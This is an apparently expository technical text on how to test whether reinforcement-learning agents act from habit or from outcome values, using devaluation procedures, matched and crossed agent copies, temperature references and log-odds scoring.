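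Setting one outcome's reward to zero does not by itself strengthen the entropy bonus relative to the other outcome's reward. The danger is greater when the devaluation phase contains no other reward, because the program then has only the bonus to maximise, and each update makes its choices more even. If the network uses the same weights in the test, its choices there can become more even too.

*MINT* (2026) describes an agent in a similar position, which had to swing up a simulated pole and received a reward only when it succeeded. With the temperature *T* fixed at 0.2, its choices remained widely spread and it never learned the task. An agent that adjusted *T* automatically did learn it, and *T* later settled between 0.06 and 0.10. But in another task with rare rewards, the automatically adjusted *T* collapsed before the agent had found any reward, and the agent failed.

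Haarnoja and colleagues introduced this automatic adjustment because the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which can change during training. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the program minimises

*J* = *T* × (*H* − *H*(target)).

Automatic adjustment lowers *T* when the agent's choices are more random than the target and raises it when they are less random. If every value shrinks to a quarter, entropy rises above the target and *T* falls until it has also shrunk to a quarter. The agent's choice probabilities then return to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the adjustment can undo a global decline.

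It can also cause one. Suppose the target is 0.89, the entropy before devaluation, and the value of going left drops from 2 to 0. The agent now mostly goes right, and entropy falls to 0.67. The program responds by raising *T* to about 1.5, which restores the target entropy but changes the agent's choices:

| | Left | Right | Idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left devalued, *T* fixed at 1 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
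| Left devalued, *T* adjusted to 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The agent goes right less often than it would with a fixed temperature, even though going right is worth as much as before. The effect at any one choice may be smaller, because the program holds entropy to the target only on average across the situations the agent encounters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this kind of temperature adjustment as usual in modern soft actor-critic. An evaluator who uses it needs to log the temperature as well as the entropy, because the entropy may look stable while the temperature changes.

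The entropy bonus can also hide a change in an outcome's value. In soft actor-critic, an action's value includes the entropy bonuses that the agent expects to receive later. With three actions, a temperature of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, these can add up to 0.1 × 1.10/(1 − 0.99) = 11. An outcome worth 2 could become worthless while the logged value fell only from 13 to 11. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) removed the bonus from the value estimates but kept it when training the policy. This greatly improved scores across 20 Atari games, and it should also make changes in an outcome's value easier to see in the logs.

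### When choices freeze

Language models that learn by reinforcement often have the opposite problem. Their entropy falls so low that they keep making the same choices. According to Petrenko and colleagues, entropy changes roughly in proportion to

−average of (*A* × *L* × *p*),

where *p* is the probability of an action, *A* is how much better than average it turned out, and *L* is how far its log probability lies above the average. Rewarding an action that the model already favours makes *A* and *L* both positive, so entropy falls. Rewarding a rare action makes *L* negative, so entropy rises. Since a capable model usually favours good actions to begin with, training mostly lowers its entropy.

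Rounding errors can also be the cause. Petrenko and colleagues found that the errors introduced by a common low-precision number format hold back increases in the probability of rare actions. A model's entropy may therefore fall faster than it would from the rewards alone.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a collapse in an agent that searches for information. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and it stopped exploring. These values are averages over all the words and word fragments the model produces, most of which are predictable anyway, so they can't be compared with the entropy of a choice between left, right and idle.

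A model that has found the best action should choose it consistently, so low entropy is not a fault in itself. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a relation between performance *R* and entropy *H*, *R* = −*a* × exp(*H*) + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. On this formula, performance improves as entropy falls, up to a maximum of *b* − *a*. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore uses the term "premature collapse" only when entropy keeps falling after reward has stopped improving. After a collapse, its research agents could still produce long sequences of nearly identical searches, so an evaluator who only counted actions would not notice the problem.

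When an agent almost always chooses the higher-valued option, a choice test can miss a drop in that option's value. Suppose going left is worth 3 and going right is worth 2, and the evaluator lowers the value of going left to 2.5. At a temperature of 1, left choices fall from 73 to 62 percent of all left and right choices. At a temperature of 0.1, they fall from almost 100 percent to 99.3 percent, a change that 100 test choices would probably not reveal. But if the value of going left fell to 0 at this lower temperature, an agent that follows the rule would switch almost completely to the right.

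Most language models do not follow the rule so directly. Training adjusts their probabilities without storing a separate value for each action, so a model has to try the alternatives before it can learn to prefer them. For a choice between two actions, the average change in the log odds per update is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in reward),

where *p* is the probability of going left. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.999, so the model learns 250 times more slowly. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* likewise reports that low entropy limits how much the policy can change.

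If the log shows that a model's choices had very low entropy before devaluation, the model might still go left almost every time after a short devaluation phase. The evaluator might call this a habit, but it is weak evidence of one because the model has barely begun to learn what going left now earns. Petrenko and colleagues found that models trained to preserve entropy were better able to learn in a new environment afterwards, so they should also change their choices sooner when an outcome loses its value.

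Randomness may also affect plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. An agent with frozen choices may therefore be slow to respond to devaluation both because it rarely tries the alternative and because its network may have become harder to change.

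## Building the test for a reinforcement learner

Further training can change everything an agent does, so an evaluator needs a world in which a general change looks different from a specific one. Suppose the agent starts each trial in a hall, with a key on one side and a coin on the other. The key opens a chest further along, and the coin buys a gem from a stall. Picking up either item closes off the other side, so the agent can pursue only one outcome per trial. It can also idle in the hall until the trial ends after 50 steps. Opening the chest or buying the gem earns 1 point, and idling to the end earns 0.1. Picking up the key or the coin earns nothing.

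The two trained actions are fetching the key and fetching the coin, and the two outcomes are the open chest and the gem.

### Two outcomes and a way to do nothing

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, simulated a choice between pressing a lever and an idle option called "leisure", with only one trained outcome. Pressing the lever earned 1 point half of the time, and leisure always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the lever stopped earning points, and the agent had another 750 trials to adjust. The longer the agent had trained, the more it still pressed the lever at the end.

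The simulation was meant to explain how practice makes behaviour inflexible. It is not a devaluation test, because it broke the link between pressing and reward without changing the reward's value, and the agent kept learning throughout. Even with a devalued reward and learning switched off, a single lever could not separate a specific change in value from a general drop in responding. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* describes a simpler simulation with two trained actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, which lead to different but equally good outcomes.

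The idle option is just as important, because without it the test would miss a general drop in value. If every value fell to a quarter of its original level, an agent that could only fetch the key or the coin would still fetch each one half of the time. An agent that can also idle, and that follows the exp(*Q*/*T*) rule with a temperature of 0.5, would idle on 24 percent of trials, up from 8 percent before the drop.

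### Training both actions equally

Two outcomes with equal rewards can still differ in value. If the agent discounts rewards by 1 percent per step and the chest is ten steps further away than the gem, the chest is worth about 10 percent less at the start. If the chest also jams one time in five, it loses another fifth of its value. The evaluator can check for such differences by running trials with only one item and comparing the agent's success rate and value estimate for each.

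Equal values do not guarantee equal practice either. An agent that happens to favour the key early gets better at fetching keys and loses no reward by ignoring coins. It may come to fetch the key almost every time, in which case coin fetching can hardly fall any further when the gem loses its value.

Training with one item per trial prevents this, because the evaluator decides how often the agent practises each action. The two kinds of trial should alternate quickly. Rats can learn about each lever in separate sessions, but a network may lose the first skill while it learns the second. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained agents on one small grid task and then on another. When the agents had no stored experiences from the first task to train on again, their scores on that task fell from 0.96 to 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12 in three runs.

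An agent trained on each item in separate trials first sees both together in the choice test, where it may do something odd, such as always turning left. The evaluator should therefore run a choice test before devaluing anything. If the agent doesn't fetch each item about equally often, the evaluator should add some trials with both items to the training. But if the aim is to learn what an agent's ordinary training has produced, the evaluator should leave that training as it is, even if it always offered both items.

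### One trained agent, four copies

The evaluator then saves a checkpoint, which is a complete record of the trained agent. It should include the network's weights and everything else that affects later training, such as the running spread of rewards, the temperature and any stored experiences. From this checkpoint, the evaluator makes four copies:

| Copy | Extra training | Chest is worth | Gem is worth |
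| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | No | 1 | 1 |
| Matched | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Chest devalued | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Gem devalued | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The last two are crossed copies, which start out identical and differ only in which outcome is devalued. Each rat takes a second test with the other food devalued, but it has to be retrained between tests and may remember the first. Using two copies replaces the second test and avoids both problems, because each copy is tested only once.

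The matched copy shows what the extra training does by itself. Suppose the copies make these choices in 100 test trials each:

| Copy | Key | Coin | Idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Matched | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Chest devalued | 15 | 55 | 30 |
| Gem devalued | 55 | 15 | 30 |

Extra training alone raises the number of idle trials from 8 to 20, and devaluing either outcome adds another 10. The learner's preference between the key and the coin reverses depending on which outcome was devalued, so the change in preference is specific to that outcome.

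Extra training can harm some behaviours more than others. Nijjer also trained agents on four tasks in a row, this time keeping every earlier experience for further training. In all three runs, the agents still did well on three of the tasks, but their scores on the second task fell to between 0.25 and 0.51. If the extra training in the example damaged only key fetching, an evaluator who compared only an untouched copy and a chest-devalued copy would see what looked like a specific effect. The matched copy would reveal the damage because it would fetch fewer keys too. Nijjer's study is small, but the problem is serious enough to justify adding the matched copy.

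Experiments on people include similar controls. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, 24 participants learned a two-stage task and later experienced a change in its second stage. Each participant completed one condition where the change called for a different first choice and a control condition where it did not.

The matched copy earns more reward during the extra training than the devalued copies do, so it cannot show how a lower total reward affects an agent. Comparing the crossed copies with each other can serve that purpose, because each loses the same amount.

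### Three ways to devalue an outcome

The evaluator can change an outcome's value through one of the agent's inputs, through further training, or by moving value from one outcome to the other. These methods can produce different kinds of general decline in responding, and some agents cannot register the change in value at all.

| Method | General declines it allows | Agents that can register it |
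| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a goal or reward-weight input, with the network's weights frozen | Odd reactions to an unfamiliar input; confusion about which item earns which outcome | Agents trained with such an input |
| Train further in a separate room | Rescaled rewards, value lost through shared weights, changes in entropy, forgetting | Agents that can work out what an action now leads to |
| Exchange value between the outcomes in a separate room | Changes in entropy, forgetting, and less of the other two | The same agents |

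### Changing an input

Some agents receive a list of reward weights, one for each kind of outcome, along with what they see. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares these weights to an animal's current taste, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal and food to a hungry one. The agent learns how much of each outcome to expect after an action, and its value for the action is

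*Q* = *n*(chest) × *w*(chest) + *n*(gem) × *w*(gem),

where each *n* is the expected amount of an outcome, with later outcomes counting for less, and each *w* is its weight. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, new weights give new values without any retraining.

Suppose fetching the key leads to 0.9 chests and no gems, and fetching the coin leads to 0.9 gems and no chests. When both weights are 1, each action has a value of 0.9. Setting the chest's weight to 0 reduces the value of fetching the key to 0 and leaves the value of fetching the coin at 0.9. The network hasn't changed, so rescaling, damage or a rise in temperature can't explain the difference.

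A global decline can still happen if the agent has not learned which item earns which outcome. Suppose it predicts 0.45 chests and 0.45 gems from either item. Both actions again start with a value of 0.9, and both fall to 0.45 when the chest becomes worthless.

An unfamiliar setting of the weights can also disturb a network that takes them as a direct input. The evaluator can avoid this by varying the weights in training. In *Successor Feature Representations* (2021), for example, agents collected three types of object, and each new task set the reward for each type to a random value between −1 and 1. But if training includes the exact settings used in the test, the network may memorise that a chest weight of 0 means "fetch the coin" and pass without having learned what coins are for. Keeping those settings out of training makes this less likely.

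In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) devalued one of two outcomes for a deep-learning agent by changing its goal. The agent saw a T-shaped maze through a simulated camera and had to reach an exit within 60 steps. The left exit earned 1,000 points and the right exit 500. The agent also received an image of its goal, taken from its own memories of the exit with the higher reward. After training, the left exit's reward dropped to zero and the goal image switched to the right exit.

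Han and colleagues ran 50 agents for each length of training and counted the exits they reached in their first two trials after the switch. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training moved from the left exit to the right. The change was less clear after 160,000 or 320,000 steps, which resembles the effect of long training on rats.

A general decline in responding would not send agents to the right exit more often, so the result for the briefly trained agents is good evidence of a specific change. It is weaker evidence that they worked out the consequences of a lost reward, because the new image indicated the right exit. The left exit was also the better one at first and the only one that lost its value, and the agents kept learning after the switch. A stricter test would give both exits equal rewards, devalue the left exit for some copies of the agent and the right exit for others, and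 freeze the weights after the switch. It would also remove the devalued exit as a goal without supplying the other as the new goal.

### Training in a separate room

An agent without such an input has to learn about the new value from experience. The evaluator provides this experience in a separate room with no keys or coins. On some trials the agent stands beside a chest that opens at a touch, and on others beside a free gem. It can take what is there or do nothing. The agent cannot reach the hall, so it cannot learn that fetching keys is no longer worthwhile. Rescorla kept the lever and the chain away from his rats during devaluation for the same reason.

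All three copies with extra training should have equal numbers of chest and gem trials. The devalued copies then still earn some reward, which makes the entropy bonus less likely to dominate training.

Whether an agent can use what it learns in this room depends on what it has stored. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of learner in *Predictive representations*. A model-free agent stores a value for each action and changes it only through further experience of that action. It never fetches a key in this room, so the value it stores for fetching one stays the same. A model-based agent predicts what each action leads to, and can work out that the key now leads to a worthless chest. An agent with a successor representation stores how often it expects to reach each later situation and combines this with the current rewards, so it too can lower the value of the key straight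 away.

A simple model-free agent will therefore keep fetching keys after the chest loses its value. This is a habit by the definitions used for rats, but the evaluator could have predicted it from the algorithm. If a model-free network does change its choices in the hall, it is probably because it uses some of the same weights in both places, and such a change could easily affect both actions.

However, the name of the algorithm does not always indicate whether the trained agent is model-based. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that a network with memory can learn to make model-based calculations even when its training algorithm is model-free.

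*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar procedure for testing whether agents use a model. The agent's world has two end points, T1, which earns 4 points, and T2, which earns 2. Once the agent has learned to go to T1, the reward there drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave. It should then go to T2 from most places outside the zone, even though it has not been outside since the change.

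Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested agents in this way with learning frozen. They compared a model-free agent with three simple model-based agents, which had all learned the first task about equally well. The model-free agent kept going to T1. One of the model-based agents switched to T2, but the other two mostly moved back and forth and reached neither.

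These two agents show a global decline unrelated to reward scaling or entropy. One updated only the value of its current location, so its values fell inside the zone while places outside kept the high values they had when T1 was worth 4. It probably approached the zone because of the old values and turned back because of the new ones. The other predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that it would keep behaving as before.

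Wan and colleagues scored agents by their average reward, which can hide this kind of failure. Ignoring the discount for time, an agent that always goes to T1 averages 1 point per trial, and so does an agent that reaches T2 on half of its trials and neither outcome on the rest. The first looks like a habit, while the second has partly switched to T2. The evaluator should therefore count how many trials end at each outcome and how many end at neither.

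Deep-learning agents had a different problem. Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a network model of their world, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted. These agents train on a store of past experiences called a replay buffer. When DreamerV2 kept its old experiences, the buffer still included the old reward at T1, and the agent's model kept predicting too much reward there. When the researchers cleared the buffer and refilled it with random behaviour, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

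In a devaluation test, the first failure could be mistaken for a habit and the second for a global decline. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a buffer that avoids both. When a new experience arrives, the buffer discards the oldest experience from nearby situations instead of the oldest one overall. This removes the outdated rewards around T1, but the agent still trains on experiences from the rest of the world. Versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better with this buffer.

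In the example world, the buffer should lose its old experiences of the devalued chest but keep those of fetching keys and coins. The agent also needs enough trials in the separate room to learn the new value. If rewards vary at random, as in the harder tests in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a single low reward may be due to chance, and the agent will need more trials.

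Like Han and colleagues, Wan and colleagues used two outcomes and devalued only one. Both groups always devalued the outcome that had been worth more, so neither group could compare crossed copies.

### Exchanging the values

Carvalho and colleagues review an experiment by Momennejad and others in which people first learned two sequences of images, one ending in 10 dollars and the other in 1 dollar. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with the rewards swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting images, which they had not seen since the swap.

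A model-free learner would still choose the start of the sequence that used to pay 10 dollars. Model-based and successor learners would both switch. To separate these two, another condition kept the rewards the same but made each sequence lead to the other's ending. A successor learner fails here because its stored predictions about the endings are out of date. People adapted in both conditions, but significantly better when only the rewards had changed, which suggests they use a mixture of model-based and successor learning. The equivalent change in the example world would be for keys to buy gems and coins to open chests.

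Swapping the 10-dollar and 1-dollar rewards is useful in a devaluation test because their average and spread stay the same, so a program that rescales rewards has nothing to adjust. This holds only if the agent encounters both outcomes equally often. An agent that could choose freely might keep choosing the outcome that used to pay 10 dollars and now pays 1, and its average reward would fall sharply.

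If the chest and the gem are both worth 1, swapping their values changes nothing, so the evaluator can instead move half a point from one to the other. In one copy the chest is worth 0.5 and the gem 1.5, and in the other the values are reversed. The total stays at 2. The spread of rewards increases, but by the same amount in both copies, so rescaling cannot explain a difference between the copies.

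This also reduces the damage through shared weights. Training lowers the weights that the two values share when the chest gives half a point less than expected, and raises them again when the gem gives half a point more. If the agent alternates between the outcomes, these changes roughly cancel. Forgetting and changes in entropy are still possible, so the matched copy remains necessary.

A swap gives a less direct answer than ordinary devaluation. If the first copy fetches more coins and fewer keys, the chest's drop in value and the gem's rise may both have contributed, just as a rat full of dry pellets may want sucrose more than before. The chest also still brings more reward than idling, so the agent has less reason to give up keys than if the chest were worthless. A swap is most useful as a second test, for an agent whose responding fell so far after ordinary devaluation that few choices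 remained to compare.

### Running the choice test

In the test, the evaluator returns all four copies to the hall, where both items are present and idling is allowed. The program must stop updating the weights, the running averages and the temperature, and must give no reward.

An agent with a memory can still learn from test trials when its weights are frozen. The networks in Moskovitz and colleagues' simulations, for example, receive the previous reward as an input at every step. Such an agent could fetch a key, open the chest, receive no reward, and choose differently on the next trial. The evaluator can prevent this by ending each trial as soon as the agent picks up an item, before it reaches the chest or the stall, and by clearing its memory between trials.

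The agent should also choose with its usual degree of randomness during the test. Many programs always take the most probable action when testing. A copy that favoured the coin by 51 percent to 49 would then fetch it every time, making a small preference look complete. Idling might never appear in the results, even if it had become three times as likely.

As with the rats' levers, the sides need balancing, so the key should be on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half. This only works if the agent saw both arrangements in training.

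A thousand test trials with copies of one agent measure that agent precisely but provide little evidence about others trained in the same way. To draw conclusions about a training method, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure with agents that start from different random weights. Wan and colleagues averaged their simplest comparison over 10 runs.

### Offering both outcomes directly

As with rats, the evaluator should also check that only the intended outcome has lost its value. Each copy, still frozen, is placed between a chest that opens at a touch and a free gem, and it can take either one or do nothing. This consumption check should come last, again without reward.

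If the devaluation worked, the chest-devalued copy should take the gem and leave the chest, and the gem-devalued copy should do the opposite. The untouched and matched copies should take each about equally often. Continued key fetching in the hall is evidence of a habit only if the copy leaves the chest in this choice test. A copy that takes neither outcome may no longer value either one, or may have become worse at acting in general.

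For a model-based agent, the evaluator can also check the rewards that its model predicts for the chest and the gem. These predictions can help tell those two explanations apart, because an agent may stop acting well while its model remains accurate. In Nijjer's four-task experiment, the agents came to perform the second task badly, but their models still distinguished success from failure on it as well as they had just after the agents learned it. Nijjer then froze the models and trained the agents only on imagined attempts. Copying the best of these attempts restored the skill in all three runs. If a copy idles in both tests but its model still predicts a full point for the gem, the gem has probably not lost its value, and the fault lies in how the agent turns its predictions into actions.

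## Scoring the choice so that a general change cannot pass for a specific one

A choice test ends with two counts, such as 15 keys and 55 coins. The evaluator has to turn them into a score, and some scores change even when the subject has only become less active or more random. Which score avoids this depends on how the general change affects the two responses.

### Differences and ratios

A hypothetical rat presses two levers, each for a different food, at 20 presses a minute per lever. A general factor *g* multiplies both rates, and a specific factor *d* multiplies only the rate for the devalued food. The rat then makes 20*gd* presses a minute for the devalued food and 20*g* for the other. The table uses *d* = 0.4, first with no general change (*g* = 1) and then with fullness halving both rates (*g* = 0.5).

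| Score | *g* = 1 (20 and 8 presses) | *g* = 0.5 (10 and 4 presses) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 12 | 6 |
| Ratio, devalued to valued | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Difference divided by total | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Share of presses on the valued lever | 71% | 71% |

The difference halves, even though devaluation was equally specific in both cases. The ratio does not change, because *g* cancels in 20*gd*/20*g* = *d*. The last two scores express the same ratio in other ways.

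Davis, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Neither amphetamine nor sub-anesthetic ketamine treatment during adolescence impairs devaluation in rats*, divide the difference in presses between the two levers by the total number of presses. They point out that a rat making 4 and 2 presses gets the same score as one making 30 and 15, so they also analysed the raw counts. Both analyses found a preference for the lever whose food was still attractive. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* instead uses the share of responses made for one outcome. Participants collected two kinds of coin, learned that the piggy bank for one kind was full, and then swiped for 90 seconds without feedback.

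Different ways of scoring the same choice test can lead to different conclusions. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats that had received a low dose of cocaine, a high dose or none learned to press two levers, and then also received one of the foods without having to press. In a later choice test, only the high-dose rats differed significantly from the untreated rats when the score was the difference in press rates. When the score was the percentage of presses, only the low-dose rats did (p = 0.02, against p = 0.07 for the high dose). Experimenters should choose the score before seeing the results, because otherwise they could have concluded here that either dose was the effective one.

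The ratio is misleading if the general change subtracts a constant from both response rates. Suppose a rat makes 20 presses a minute for sucrose and 10 for pellets because the sucrose lever is easier to press, and a meal lowers each rate by 5, to 15 and 5. The ratio of pellet to sucrose presses falls from 0.5 to 0.33, as if the pellets had lost value, while the difference stays at 10. A meal of chow, which neither lever delivers, can show which score to use. The general effect is multiplicative if chow leaves the ratio unchanged and subtractive if it leaves the difference unchanged.

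Starting with equal rates is safer, because 20 and 20 remain equal whether the rat loses half its presses or 5 from each lever. If the rates are unequal, testing the rat once with each food devalued also helps, provided the experimenter averages the logarithms of the ratios. In the last example, the ratio of devalued to valued presses is 0.33 after a meal of pellets and 3 after a meal of sucrose. The plain average of these ratios is 1.67, as if the rat preferred whatever it had just eaten. Their logarithms, −1.1 and 1.1, correctly average to 0.

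Some researchers divide each test rate by the subject's own rate in training. Klossek and colleagues did so because the children trained with one butterfly at a time had touched it faster than the children who had a choice. Scores could exceed 100 percent because no cartoons interrupted the touching during the test. The comparison between a child's two butterflies is still fair, but a score of 100 percent does not mean the child's interest was unchanged.

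Dividing by the training rate does not remove a general change that happens during the test. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had earned food often in one part of each session and rarely in another. Devaluation reduced pressing in both parts, but by different amounts (p = 0.001). Rats with and without devaluation also kept up more of their earlier pressing in the part where food had been frequent. Devaluation could therefore produce a larger difference there even if it removed the same proportion of presses in both parts.

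### Log odds for an agent

A change in temperature neither multiplies an agent's choice probabilities by one factor nor subtracts a constant from them. For an agent that follows the exp(*Q*/*T*) rule, the probability of fetching the key divided by that of fetching the coin is exp(*Q*(key)/*T*) / exp(*Q*(coin)/*T*). The logarithm of this ratio is the log odds:

log odds = (*Q*(key) − *Q*(coin))/*T*.

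The log odds of choosing one outcome over the other don't depend on the value of idling, and adding the same amount to both outcomes' values doesn't change them. But they still depend on the temperature, so a single agent's log odds can be misleading.

Suppose fetching the key is worth 2 and fetching the coin is worth 1. At a temperature of 1, the log odds are 1, and the agent takes the key on 73 percent of the trials on which it takes either item. If the devaluation phase doubles the temperature, the log odds fall to 0.5 and the share falls to 62 percent. Devaluing the chest would have the same effect at the original temperature if it lowered the value of fetching the key by 0.5.

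van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, show that a researcher can estimate either the scale of a learner's rewards or its temperature from choices only by assuming a value for the other.

### What the crossed copies add

The evaluator can get around this by comparing the crossed copies. Let *D* be *Q*(key) − *Q*(coin) before devaluation, and let *s* be the value that an action loses when its outcome is devalued. The log odds of taking the key are then

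(*D* − *s*)/*T* in the chest-devalued copy, and
(*D* + *s*)/*T* in the gem-devalued copy.

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the agent's original preference and gives 2*s*/*T*. A higher temperature makes the result smaller, but it is zero only if *s* is zero. The table shows this for *D* = 1, with the share of keys in brackets.

| | Chest devalued | Gem devalued | Difference in log odds |
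| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *s* = 0, *T* = 1 | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) | 0 |
| *s* = 0, *T* = 2 | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0 |
| *s* = 1, *T* = 1 | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) | 2 |
| *s* = 1, *T* = 2 | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) | 1 |

If devaluing one outcome also lowers the value of the other action by *c*, the result is 2(*s* − *c*)/*T*, so any loss the two actions share does not count as specific.

For the crossed copies in the hall, the log odds are log(15/55) = −1.3 and log(55/15) = 1.3, a difference of 2.6. If a copy never takes one of the items, the log odds are infinite, so a common fix is to add one half to both counts.

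The derivation assumes that both copies end up with the same temperature. They may not, for instance if one outcome was worth more and its loss changed the scale of rewards more. Suppose that devaluing the chest leaves the temperature at 2 and devaluing the gem leaves it at 1. With *D* = 1 and *s* = 0, the log odds are 0.5 and 1. The difference is 0.5, although neither outcome has lost any value in particular. In general, with temperatures *T*(chest) and *T*(gem), the difference is

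*D* × (1/*T*(gem) − 1/*T*(chest)) + *s* × (1/*T*(gem) + 1/*T*(chest)).

The first term is the false effect, and it disappears if *D* is 0, which is the main reason to match the two values before devaluing anything. Matching helps even if the agent doesn't follow the exp(*Q*/*T*) rule exactly, because an agent with no reason to prefer either item should take each about equally often, however random its choices become.

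The evaluator can only match the values approximately. If the untouched copy takes 46 keys and 46 coins in 100 trials, its true log odds could still be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. With the same proportions in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to about ±0.13. If the temperature then doubled in only one copy, the false difference would be less than 0.07, far below 2.6.

A reversal of preference is good evidence of a specific change in value, even without matching. A change in temperature can weaken a preference for the key but cannot reverse it. If the chest-devalued copy mostly takes coins and the gem-devalued copy mostly takes keys, unequal temperatures alone cannot explain the difference.

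### Two more outcomes to measure the temperature

The evaluator can also estimate how much the temperature has changed by adding two outcomes of unequal value that are not themselves devalued, say a shell worth 3 and a feather worth 1. The agent chooses between these in the same hall, on separate trials from those with the key and the coin. At a temperature of 1, its log odds of taking the shell are (3 − 1)/1 = 2, a probability of 88 percent. If the log odds fall to 1, a probability of 73 percent, either the temperature has doubled or all values have halved. The evaluator does not need to know which, since both have the same effect on the choice between the key and the coin.

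In the failure case, the chest-devalued copy would have log odds of 1 for the shell, and the gem-devalued copy would have 2. Dividing each copy's log odds for the key by its log odds for the shell gives 0.5 for both copies (0.5/1 and 1/2), which removes the false difference.

The shell and the feather must differ in value, because two equally good outcomes give log odds of 0 at any temperature. They should not differ too much, because an agent that takes the shell on 99.3 percent of trials chooses the feather too rarely for a precise estimate. The method also assumes that devaluing the chest does not change the difference in value between the shell and the feather. A second pair of reference outcomes provides a check on this assumption, because if it holds, both pairs should indicate the same change in temperature.

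Without such a reference, the evaluator cannot compare effect sizes between agents. Suppose devaluation lowers an action's value by 1 in an agent with a temperature of 1, and by 2 in an agent with a temperature of 4. The crossed copies of these agents give log-odds differences of 2 and 1, so the agent whose values changed more gets the lower score. The agents' log odds of choosing the shell over the feather are 2 and 0.5. Dividing by these gives 1 and 2, which puts the agents in the right order, provided the difference in value between the shell and the feather is the same for both.

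Social scientists have the same difficulty with statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, analysed promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article appeared to raise a man's odds of promotion by about 8 percent and a woman's by about 4 percent. But these models divide every effect by the amount of unexplained variation, just as log odds divide values by the temperature. If unmeasured factors mattered more for women's careers, all the effects would look smaller for women. Once Allison allowed for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Researchers can still test whether an effect exists. To compare its size across groups, they need at least one effect they can assume is equal in both, and the shell and the feather serve that purpose here.

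Correcting for differences in randomness can hide a real difference in preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated one group with real preferences and another that chose at random, and found that a researcher who lets the groups differ in randomness may conclude that both have the same preferences. An agent that picks items at random could likewise be mistaken for one that values them normally but chooses at a very high temperature. If an agent's log odds for the shell are close to zero, the evaluator should not divide by them, and should conclude only that its choices provide too little information about its values. Davis, Burton and Kragt recommend reporting each group's scale along with the rescaled preferences, which here means reporting each copy's log odds for the shell.

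### Counting agents, not trials

If the question is about the training method, ten agents run for 1,000 trials each are a sample of ten. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a trained agent to a single rat and the algorithm that produced it to a subspecies. Agents trained with the same algorithm differ because they start with different random weights and have different experiences.

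Pseudoreplication is treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they came from separate subjects. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring. They found that 46 percent made this mistake and only 22 percent clearly counted the right unit. A reply, *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, argues that repeated measurements of one mouse are not independent if the researcher wants to learn about more than that mouse. By the same reasoning, if an evaluator only wants to know about one agent that is about to be deployed, that agent's trials are the right sample.

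All the copies of an agent count together as one subject. For each independently trained agent, the evaluator should therefore calculate one number, the difference in log odds between its crossed copies. Suppose that ten agents give these scores:

2.6, 1.8, 2.2, 0.3, 2.9, 1.5, 2.4, −0.1, 2.0, 1.4

The mean is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 0.97, so the 95 percent confidence interval is 1.7 ± 2.26 × 0.97/√10, or about 1.0 to 2.4. If the evaluator instead pooled 700 choices between the key and the coin from every copy, the interval would be only about ±0.07. That is almost ten times too narrow, because pooling ignores the differences between agents. With three agents and the same spread, the multiplier rises from 2.26 to 4.30 and the interval runs from −0.7 to 4.1, which includes zero.

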